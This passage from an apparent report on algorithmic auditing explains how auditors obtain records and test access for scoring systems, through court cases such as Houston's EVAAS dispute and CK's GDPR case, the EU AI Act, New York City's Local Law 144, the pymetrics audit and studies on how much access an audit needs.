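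Teachers in Houston did better, in a case where the score counted for more. Their school district rated them with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the company SAS, which compares the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average. The difference is divided by its standard error, a measure of how much it might vary by chance, and a result below −2 puts the teacher in the lowest of five bands. If a teacher's students fall 3 points short of average growth, a standard error of 1.49 gives −2.01 and a standard error of 1.51 gives −1.99, so a tiny change in the standard error can decide the band. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

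SAS withheld its algorithms from both the school district and the teachers, and the district admitted that it did not check the teachers' scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court had overturned the dismissals of two air traffic controllers. They had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not retest the urine samples, which no longer existed. The Houston court held that teachers were also entitled to test the accuracy of their results for themselves, and it refused to throw out their claim before trial.

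The court did not order SAS to disclose anything. It held that if an agency makes such serious decisions with a secret algorithm that denies people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". A lawsuit of this kind can thus end the use of a system without anyone learning what was wrong with it.

The court also defined accuracy narrowly, to mean that SAS had run its own calculation correctly on the right data. The teachers separately argued that the scores were not a rational way to identify effective teachers, but lost because the US constitution lets governments use blunt tools that bear some rational relation to a legitimate aim. Their successful argument could expose a typing mistake or a software bug, but only the failed one could have challenged the use of a target that was a stand-in for effective teaching.

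Houston's school district also argued that the score was just one factor a hearing officer might consider. The court rejected this because the district had set a target for removing low-scoring teachers and had made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the trial judge's statement that the scores had not changed the sentence helped defeat Loomis's challenge. Anyone bringing such a challenge should therefore find out how often officials depart from the score.

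In the EU, the argument starts from a person's right to information about how their data is used. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved to the customer, whom the Court of Justice calls CK, but the company claimed trade secrecy. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The city office responsible for enforcement then decided that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing more. The information CK had received implied that her credit standing was very good, even though the assessment had rated her a poor risk.

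The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The company need not disclose the full algorithm, but sending a complex formula isn't enough, because the explanation must be intelligible. For CK, the person in the case, it might be enough to explain how far different data about her would have changed the result.

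A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret can no longer simply refuse to provide it. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret.

The ruling is of limited use for finding inherited errors. If CK is told that she would have passed with a different address, she learns that the address matters, but not whether the records used to set its weight were accurate. The right also belongs to the person scored, so a researcher cannot invoke it. It covers the use of that person's data, and so probably not the records of past customers that the model learned from.

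In a September 2025 case about public software, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. According to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), the court held that neither intellectual property nor national security is an automatic ground for refusal. Civio, the Spanish organisation that brought the case, first asked for the code in 2018. The freedom-of-information authority refused on grounds of intellectual property and personal data, according to FSFE (2026), a group that campaigns for free software.

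The government developed BOSCO itself, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), so the case did not test a private vendor's claim to secrecy. Source code also reveals less about a learned model, whose errors come from its training records. Vink's *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (2026) reports that Civio is preparing new requests that cite the judgment, and that its priorities include algorithms in social security and public employment services.

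### Testing without permission

An outsider may still be able to test a system through its public interface without access to its internals. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* describes several ways to do this. Volunteers can share the results they received, a program can query the system repeatedly and record the answers (scraping), or the auditor can create fake accounts with chosen characteristics. Fake accounts suit paired tests best because the auditor controls every detail of the accounts.

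The first obstacle is the terms of service, which are a contract between the user and the company. Many contain clauses meant to limit testing. A company can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing, and the threat of a lawsuit alone may stop an auditor who cannot afford a court case.

Auditors also risk prosecution under computer-misuse laws, which were written to punish hackers. In the United States, they have feared that breaking a website's terms would count as unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court ruled that researchers who break those terms to collect data do not commit a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. Neither decision prevents a company from suing for breach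 of contract. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, quote an auditor who called legal risk probably the biggest barrier, and add that this view persisted after courts narrowed the Act.

French law is less favourable to outside auditors. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) examines French law and the wider European rules, and concludes that an outside auditor needs a right to audit, granted by law or by the platform, and otherwise risks prosecution whatever the audit finds. A judge may also reject a test that used real people's CVs without their consent, while conclusions drawn from invented data have less value as evidence.

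Many automated decision systems have no public interface. To test a benefits or credit system without permission, an auditor would have to submit applications from people who don't exist, which may be fraud.

Copyright restricts copying a system's code and manuals, and sometimes its training data. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute also bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024). In the 2024 round, researchers sought an exemption for studying the trustworthiness of generative AI. The federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration supported an exemption, but Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, advised against it. According to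 Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201.

The refusal to exempt AI trustworthiness research from section 1201 helped researchers in one respect. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office considered that section 1201 does not apply to several common ways of testing AI, which gives auditors an answer to some legal threats. Auditors who must break a digital lock still have no exemption for this kind of research. The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, and the deadline for petitions passed in August 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports a plan to renew all but one of the existing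 exemptions, but AI trustworthiness research has none to renew.

### Privacy and other people's records

Training records describe real people, often including their illnesses, debts or arrests, so privacy law may prevent a vendor from sharing them even if it wants to. Under the GDPR, one person's access to data must not harm the rights of others. The Court of Justice held in CK's case that this rule does not justify withholding everything. As with trade secrets, the company must submit the disputed records to the authority or a court, which decides what to release.

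Checking even one score can require other people's records. An expert appointed by the Vienna court advised that, to verify the explanation, CK would need a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In Houston, each teacher's score depended on the test results of students across the state, and the district let teachers see only a small part of these.

Removing names reduces the risk to privacy but also limits the audit, because matching training records with an independent outcome usually requires a name or an identity number. A trusted third party can match the records and then replace the names with codes before the auditor sees them. Even then, a birth date, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may together identify someone, so the auditor still has to keep the file secure.

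### When no single party holds the data

Sometimes an organisation that says it doesn't have the data really doesn't. Houston's school district rejected the teachers' requests partly because it did not have SAS's information. The Texas rule against contracting out of disclosure does not help here, because a district can disclose only what it has. Similarly, in CK's case, the phone company made the decision but Dun & Bradstreet calculated the score. The score Dun & Bradstreet showed CK apparently came from a different calculation than the score it had supplied to the phone company.

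The vendor may also lack information about its own training data. Suppose it trained a credit model on repayment records bought from a debt collector. The vendor can show an auditor the records, if the purchase contract allows, but it may not know whether the collector's staff recorded disputed bills as unpaid. Only the collector can answer that, and it has no contract with the auditor or the lender using the model.

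Products built on language models are even harder to audit. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can be instructed to summarise or rate documents. A vendor of hiring software might rent one from an AI company and send it each CV with instructions for scoring. The vendor has the instructions, and perhaps some CVs that recruiters rated, but it has never seen the text that trained the model. Even with access to all the vendor's files, an auditor could not examine the source of most of what the model learned.

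An auditor should first ask each party what it received, from whom and on what terms. The contracts between the parties may show who can release the records, and reviewing them costs much less than a legal fight with a party that turns out not to have the records.

### Vendors' reasons and confidential review

Vendors also have reasons to refuse besides hiding mistakes, such as the risk that an auditor could copy the model. A score that adds up 20 weighted inputs has 21 unknown numbers, the 20 weights and a starting value, so 21 well-chosen queries can reveal the whole formula if the system returns exact scores. Complex models take many more queries to copy, but some audits involve making such a copy. Le Merrer and colleagues describe a method in which the auditor trains a substitute model on the system's answers, improves it with further queries, and studies the substitute.

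A vendor can reduce the risk of an auditor copying its model through queries by limiting the number of queries, rounding the scores or requiring the auditor to delete any substitute model. However, rounding can hide a small difference between two paired cases, and a vendor that counts an auditor's queries can also recognise them and answer them differently. The risk does not justify withholding the training data, because an auditor can read the records without querying the system, although the records may be valuable in themselves.

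Vendors also worry that applicants will learn the rule and adjust their answers to it. This is plausible for facts that applicants report and nobody checks, such as how often they have fallen. It is much less plausible for criminal history, which makes up most of the information behind the COMPAS risk scores, according to Northpointe's own guide. In the EU, people subject to fully automated decisions have a right to learn how their data led to the result, so a vendor can't keep its logic entirely from them. An auditor can also report errors without publishing the weights.

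Vendors can also fairly object to the cost of an audit, since someone has to extract the records, protect them and answer the auditor's questions. Houston's school district told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. The judge was troubled that the district put cost before accuracy, and even more troubled that one wrong score could alter all the others. A system this expensive to correct probably needs checking before anyone relies on it.

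Confidential review addresses much of the concern about copying, gaming and personal data, because the reviewer can see the material without making it public. In trade secret lawsuits, EU law lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Courts can also publish the judgment with the secret passages removed. Staff of data protection authorities are bound to secrecy even after they leave the job. However, the people affected by the system may see only the reviewer's conclusions.

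How much an auditor can find depends on the terms of the review. Zeidman (2026), in *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis*, argues that parties with weak cases exploit technologically outdated protective orders, the court orders that govern how experts handle confidential material. Zeidman is an expert witness and stands to gain from easier access, but the Houston case also shows that partial access can fail. The teachers' expert testified that checking the scores would require SAS's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. For a learned model, an auditor should also ask for the training records and labelling manuals, and for permission to run the software with suitable tools.

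## How auditors obtain records, data and test access

Access is easiest to secure before the deployer signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. After that, an auditor needs the vendor's consent or a legal right, and legal rights can take years to enforce.

### Contract clauses at purchase

A contract that grants only a right "to audit" can lead to disputes about what that right covers. A useful clause specifies access to the training records and their labels, the instructions given to labelers, a log of model versions, and a test account that returns exact scores without affecting real cases. It also lets the deployer appoint an outside auditor and publish the findings. A vendor that bought its data or rents its model needs matching commitments from its own suppliers. Without such a clause, a deployer may be unable to show people how their scores were calculated, as happened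 with Houston's school district.

EU law will make some of these promises compulsory. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This will help a vendor that has rented a language model, but it gives the deployer no rights of its own.

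Contractual access rights are available as soon as both sides sign, but only the parties can use them. An agency that has defended a system in public may prefer not to look for errors in it, and the people the system scores usually can't force the agency to check.

### A voluntary audit: pymetrics

Vendors sometimes agree to an audit because a good result helps sales. In 2020 the US start-up pymetrics let a team from Northeastern University examine its software for screening job applicants (Wilson, Ghosh et al., *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, 2021). Applicants play twelve games derived from psychological studies. For each job, pymetrics has the client's best employees, typically 50 to 100 people, play the same games, then trains a model to distinguish them from a comparison group. The training label is therefore "high performer", based on the client's own job performance records.

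Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a separate set of players, usually more than 10,000, who have stated their sex and ethnicity. It applies the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The auditors' main task was to check whether pymetrics did this.

The auditors of pymetrics had close to white-box access. They read the company's internal manuals and source code, including a blank template and the completed programs for seven clients. For one of those clients, they also received the data used to train and test the model. They worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics set up. Afterwards, they watched an employee train and release a model to confirm that the code matched what the company used in practice. They still had to assume that pymetrics had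 given them representative files.

pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. It paid in full before it received the findings, so it could not withhold money over a bad result. The contract, signed in March 2020, kept only the code, data and manuals confidential. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, and they did not reveal their tests in advance. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, but according to the auditors they did not alter the methods or results.

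pymetrics passed. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use sex or ethnicity as inputs to the model. The auditors did find that nothing in the software prevented an employee from releasing an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which they considered reasonable protection.

The two sides had agreed that the auditors would not question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black men. The auditors also did not assess whether the games measure real abilities or whether those abilities matter for the job, because they were computer scientists and considered this beyond their expertise. As a result, nobody checked the labels, and the audit would not have revealed if a client's managers had picked the wrong people as high performers.

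In one test, the auditors tried to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the data on the client's employees. They counted an attempt as defeated if the software still produced a model with balanced pass rates. By that standard, a model trained on invented performance ratings would pass as long as each group succeeded at a similar rate.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, object that pymetrics compromised the auditors' independence by helping to frame the questions. A voluntary audit of HireVue, another hiring vendor, examined much less. The consulting firm ORCAA reviewed the documentation for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue then required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the results.

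Research from other industries supports the concern about who selects and pays auditors. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. They also cite a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. The advance payment at pymetrics dealt with one source of pressure, but the company still had a say in who audited it. A fund that pays and assigns auditors would remove that influence too.

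### Public records and requests for personal data

Where a public agency uses the system, an auditor may be able to get the agency's own records under freedom-of-information law, but first has to know that the system exists. Raji and colleagues suggest looking in US sources such as the New York police's disclosures of their surveillance technologies, which they must make, and the notices federal agencies publish when they create or change a set of records about identifiable people. An auditor can sensibly start by requesting the contract, the user manual and any study of the system's accuracy, since the agency may hold these even if the vendor keeps the model.

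Records requests can take years if the agency resists. Civio's effort to obtain the BOSCO code took seven years. A request fails if the agency never had the material or if an exemption such as trade secrecy applies.

People can also ask for data about themselves. Under the GDPR, a company normally has one month to reply and can take two more for complex requests. Each reply covers one person's inputs and perhaps a score, but a campaign group can ask many people to share theirs. Comparing the replies may show that several files contain the same false entry, or that similar applicants received very different scores. Former customers whose cases became training data could in principle ask for their own records and check whether the labels are true, provided the company can still link the records to them.

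Pooled replies are a poor guide to how common an error is, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to take part. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 applicants, or 5 per cent. If one in ten of those 500 shares their data, but only one in a hundred of the others does, the group receives 50 wrong refusals and 95 other cases, so wrong refusals make up 34 per cent of its sample. The group can show that the errors are real and look for what the cases have in common, but it needs a random sample to estimate the rate.

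### Regulators' powers under the EU AI Act

Regulators can demand material that a vendor would not volunteer. The European Union's AI Act gives them extensive access to high-risk systems, but as of December 2026 the duties on providers of those systems have not yet started. A July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. For systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

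Many existing systems will stay exempt for longer. A vendor that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Vendors and regulators could well disagree about whether retraining on newer records is such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

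Once the duties apply, Article 10 will cover several of the faults that cause inherited errors. According to the text on activeMind.legal, providers must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which should reveal when a target is a stand-in for something else. They must look for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in predictive policing. The data must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", and the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies this standard to labels too. The qualifier in that standard, which the summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits, lets a provider argue that it could not reasonably have removed the errors that remain.

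Providers must also write technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies, although smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 74 entitles market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, to full access to this documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. The data are more useful than source code to an auditor looking for wrong labels. Authorities can obtain source code only on a reasoned request and under further conditions, one of which is that they need it to assess compliance.

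These powers belong to regulators. Under the amended Act, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the market surveillance authority. Researchers, journalists and the people these systems score do not have this access, so their best option may be to bring a regulator enough evidence to justify an investigation.

The amendment also allows companies, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party receives or accesses the data. An outside auditor who wants error rates by ethnicity may therefore have to write the calculation and let the company run it, which makes it harder to confirm that the company used the right records.

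### Colorado, California and the federal challenge

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, required vendors to give deployers summaries of their training data and required deployers to assess high-risk systems every year. The state's attorney general could demand the summaries and assessments. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026 while it reconsidered the law, so auditors should rely on the current statute rather than summaries of the original.

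California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions such as lending, housing and employment. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must notify people beforehand and, on request, explain how the technology reached a decision about them. Like the GDPR's right to an explanation, this helps the person affected but doesn't give auditors access to the training data. Separate state rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which makes it more likely that the records will still exist when an auditor looks for them.

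State laws of this kind face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name and directed the Justice Department to form a task force to contest state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself override a state statute; that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### Court-ordered disclosure

Litigation is usually the last resort because of its cost and because it needs a claimant whom the system has harmed. It can also produce records that no other route has, as when a court ordered Idaho to disclose its formula for care budgets. Settlements can also provide access. Raji and colleagues describe one that allowed the American Civil Liberties Union, representing housing groups, a trade union and individual job seekers, to study discrimination in Facebook's advertising system.

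Claimants may not get the material even after a favourable ruling, as the Houston teachers and CK both found. They should ask the court early to order the other side to preserve old model versions and training records, because a vendor may replace the system before the judge decides who may see it.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

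The audits compare how often the tool favours people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so it is 1 for men and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women. A ratio below 0.8 breaks the four-fifths rule, so this tool just meets it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

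If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 60 of those are men and 40 are women, the actual interview rates are 0.12 and 0.08, a ratio of 0.67.

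For *Auditing the Audits* (FAccT 2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because New York City kept no public register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report they cite found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

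Not every missing audit is a violation. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, which makes non-compliance hard to prove, as Gerchick and colleagues note. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study, is named for this situation. Some employers stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

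Many of the published audits reveal little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by different companies. Auditors may also use invented test data when real data are too scarce. They did so in 16 per cent of the 44 reports, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores contain no information about how the tool treats anyone.

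At least one impact ratio fell below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. The true number may be higher, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and the ratios leave these people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and a further x applicants are of unknown group, the group's selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

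s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Both limits assume that every applicant whose group is unknown belongs to the group in question. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them. In the earlier example, 20 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's selection rate between 40/120 and 60/120. If the men's rate stayed at 0.5, the impact ratio would be between 0.67 and 1.

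With limits of this kind, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Companies nevertheless presented the audits as reassurance. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

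Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one. The department had particular difficulty when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Without a notice or a published audit, rejected applicants have little reason to suspect that software was involved, and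 therefore little reason to complain.

The city has promised improvements, according to the title of *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which produces audits under the law. The same weakness affects the city government's own systems. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (Route Fifty, 2026) describes a separate state audit, in which one concern was the city's reliance on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

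### How a system trained on wrong labels passes

Better enforcement would not make these audits detect inherited errors, because an impact ratio uses only each applicant's group and whether the tool selected them, not whether that decision was right.

Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on managers' past ratings. The managers rated men fairly accurately, but they marked down capable women who had worked part-time and favoured less capable women who stayed late. The vendor notices that the model selects too few women and adjusts it until the selection rates match. This could be the result for 200 new applicants:

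| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 50 | 50 |
| Selected | 50 | 50 |
| Selected and would do well | 40 | 25 |
| Rejected but would have done well | 10 | 25 |

Both selection rates are 0.5, so the impact ratio is 1, the best possible result. Yet the system rejects half of the capable women and only a fifth of the capable men. The vendor's adjustment changed how many women the model selects, but the wrong ratings still determine which ones. If the managers had misjudged men just as badly, the system would reject half of the capable people in each group, and the ratio would still be 1.

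A low impact ratio can occur even when the labels are correct. If a job legally requires a licence that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women hold, a system that correctly selects every licence holder has an impact ratio of 0.67. The requirement may deserve scrutiny, but the records are accurate. To find out whether the labels are wrong, an auditor has to compare the decisions with an independent outcome, such as a blind assessment of applicants' work, or examine how the managers produced their ratings.

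## How much access and how many cases an audit needs

Every extra level of access takes the auditor more time and money, and sometimes a lawsuit, so it helps to know which level a question requires. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they use "audit" to refer to different tasks.

### The dispute over black-box access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define an audit broadly, as an assessment of "models and methods" against set criteria, so it covers how a developer built the system as well as what the system does. They add "outside-the-box" access to the black-box, grey-box and white-box types. This is access to information about the system's development and use, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

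Critics make five objections to audits that rely on black-box access. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't study the system's parts separately. A system can pass a simple discrimination test while its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to pass it. Techniques that explain a decision from outside the system often pick out the wrong cause. Finally, an auditor who finds a fault this way learns little about how to repair it.

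Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing business, rejected all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She thinks the auditor's job is to determine whether something is going wrong, and the engineers who will fix it should find out where. An auditor paid to do both would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. O'Neil uses all the historical data she can get, rather than guessing at inputs, and looks at how the system treated real people. If it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she does not mind how it reaches its decisions.

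Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University and her co-authors take a position between these two. They consider black-box access the minimum for any audit and often a reasonable balance, since it protects trade secrets and personal data and makes audits easier to standardise. Whether an auditor needs more depends on the case. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues describe an audit more narrowly than Casper does, as checking whether a system satisfies predetermined criteria.

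The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. O'Neil gets her historical data from companies that cooperate or from regulators who insist on it, so she has far more data than an outsider with a public web form. Casper and colleagues write mainly about large generative models, where the possible inputs are practically endless. White-box access adds little for a simple weighted score, because an auditor can work out the formula from a few dozen exact scores.

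O'Neil's separation of detection from diagnosis is harder to maintain for inherited errors, because a vendor who learns only that there is a gap between groups can equalise the selection rates and leave the wrong labels in place. The choice of test also matters. O'Neil gives the example of a health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness and treated Black patients badly. An auditor who compared its predictions with later costs could have found them accurate for both groups, and only a comparison with the patients' actual illnesses would expose the fault. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that test data can reinforce the biases in a dataset.

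### Simulated audits with degraded data

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how far poor data can mislead an auditor who only has to estimate a gap between groups. They acted as both the company and the auditor. One model used records of 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia to predict whether they would reoffend within three years. The other used 221,702 survey records to predict whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They trained each model on 70 per cent of its records, kept the rest for the audit, and repeated this over 100 random splits. They then degraded the audit data in various ways and compared the results with those from the full data.

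They simulated three levels of access, each of which real auditors have had:

| What the auditor has | Real example |
|---|---|
| A table of correct and incorrect predictions for each group | The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax authority's childcare benefit fraud model this way, and its analysis served in court as evidence of indirect discrimination |
| Individual records with true outcomes, plus the model's predictions or permission to query it | ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS |
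| Individual records with true outcomes, and knowledge of the type of model but no predictions, so that the auditor trains a copy | La Quadrature du Net, a French campaign group, rebuilt the family benefits agency's fraud model, though it had to test its copy on invented claimants |

Small samples sometimes reversed the direction of the estimated gap. The parole model disadvantaged Black people, with a true gap of −0.07 in the rate of predicted reoffending. The estimated gap was positive in over 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people and in 25 per cent of samples of 500, so an auditor using one of those samples would have concluded that the model disadvantaged White people. Such reversals were very unlikely when the true gap was large.

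Summary tables worked well for estimating the gap, even after Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to protect privacy. Their technique, differential privacy, makes it hard to tell from the published counts whether any particular person is in the data. The privacy budget, ε, controls the noise, which shifts each count by 1/ε on average. With 1,000 records, estimates of the gap became reliable at an ε of about 0.5, an average shift of two people per count. With more than 5,000 records, an ε of 0.05 was enough, even though the average shift was 20. A company therefore can't easily cite privacy as a reason to withhold such tables. But an auditor who has only the tables cannot regroup the people in them or investigate individual cases.

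Companies sometimes remove inputs from the individual records they share, to avoid disclosing more than necessary, and the auditor may not notice. This doesn't affect the estimate if the records already include the model's predictions. If the auditor has to run the model on the incomplete records, the missing inputs can make the estimates unreliable. This happened with the insurance model once two or three of its least important inputs were missing, and with the parole model after five to seven. Where the true gap was large, missing inputs made it look smaller. An auditor should therefore insist on a full list of the model's inputs before accepting any records.

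Gaps in the records of one group also distorted the results. Zaccour and colleagues deleted values of the five most important inputs for the disadvantaged group only. With 1 per cent of those values missing, an average of 72 per cent of the estimates fell within the range obtained from the full data, but only 25 per cent did when the auditor had to train a copy of the model. Missing values tended to make a fair model look unfair and a very unfair one look slightly better. An auditor would often have reached the same conclusion even when the estimate changed.

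Synthetic data performed worst. A program learns the statistical patterns in real records and generates artificial records that resemble them, so a company can share detailed data without exposing anyone. The consulting firm Deloitte and the organisation Algorithm Audit have both presented this as an audit tool. Zaccour and colleagues tried four such programs. PrivBayes produced data that suggested equal treatment however large the true gap was, and the other three understated the gap. The people in synthetic data are also artificial, so an auditor looking for inherited errors has no case files to check their labels against.

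With the same number of test records, auditing with a trained copy of the model worked about as well as auditing with the model's own predictions. But training the copy uses most of the auditor's records, so the parole audit would have needed about 160 per cent more records. The simulated auditor also knew the model's type and settings and had records from the same source as the company's. Zaccour and colleagues expect misleading results when auditors lack these advantages.

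### Queries, computing power and model internals

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) asked in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. For their fairness study, they trained 1,650 small neural networks that each make a yes-or-no decision from five inputs, including group membership. They rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training, which produced models with a wide range of gaps between groups.

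The auditor in this study was another neural network, which Goyal and colleagues call a probe. It estimated the gap from between 4 and 100 queries and the model's responses. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's decisions. Higher levels added the raw score, and then the model's internal layers one at a time. The size of the probe, from 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers, represented computing power. Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on 1,155 of the models and tested them on 253 others.

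| Resource increased | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Size of the probe | 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries |
| Number of queries | 0.04 to 0.10, for probes with 10,000 or more adjustable numbers |
| Access to internals | 0.01 to 0.03 |

An error of 0.10 is as large as the difference between approving 50 and 60 per cent of applicants, so queries and computing power mattered a good deal, while access to internals mattered fairly little. Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that a group gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain everything the auditor needs.

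The finding about queries should carry over to real audits because it follows from ordinary sampling. With 50 queries per group and approval rates near one half, the simple difference between the two groups' approval rates has a standard error of 0.1, and only more queries will reduce it.

The finding about computing power is less general. An auditor who subtracts two rates needs almost no computing power. The probe needs it because it has to learn the task from more than a thousand other models whose true gaps are known. No auditor of a real benefits system has such a set of models. Some of the smallest probes were also barely usable. With 100 queries, they had to pass 5,450 numbers through layers one neuron wide, so part of the gain from a larger probe came from removing that bottleneck.

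Access to internals mattered much more in a second study in the same paper, on detecting developers who report false outputs.

### The access needed to check labels

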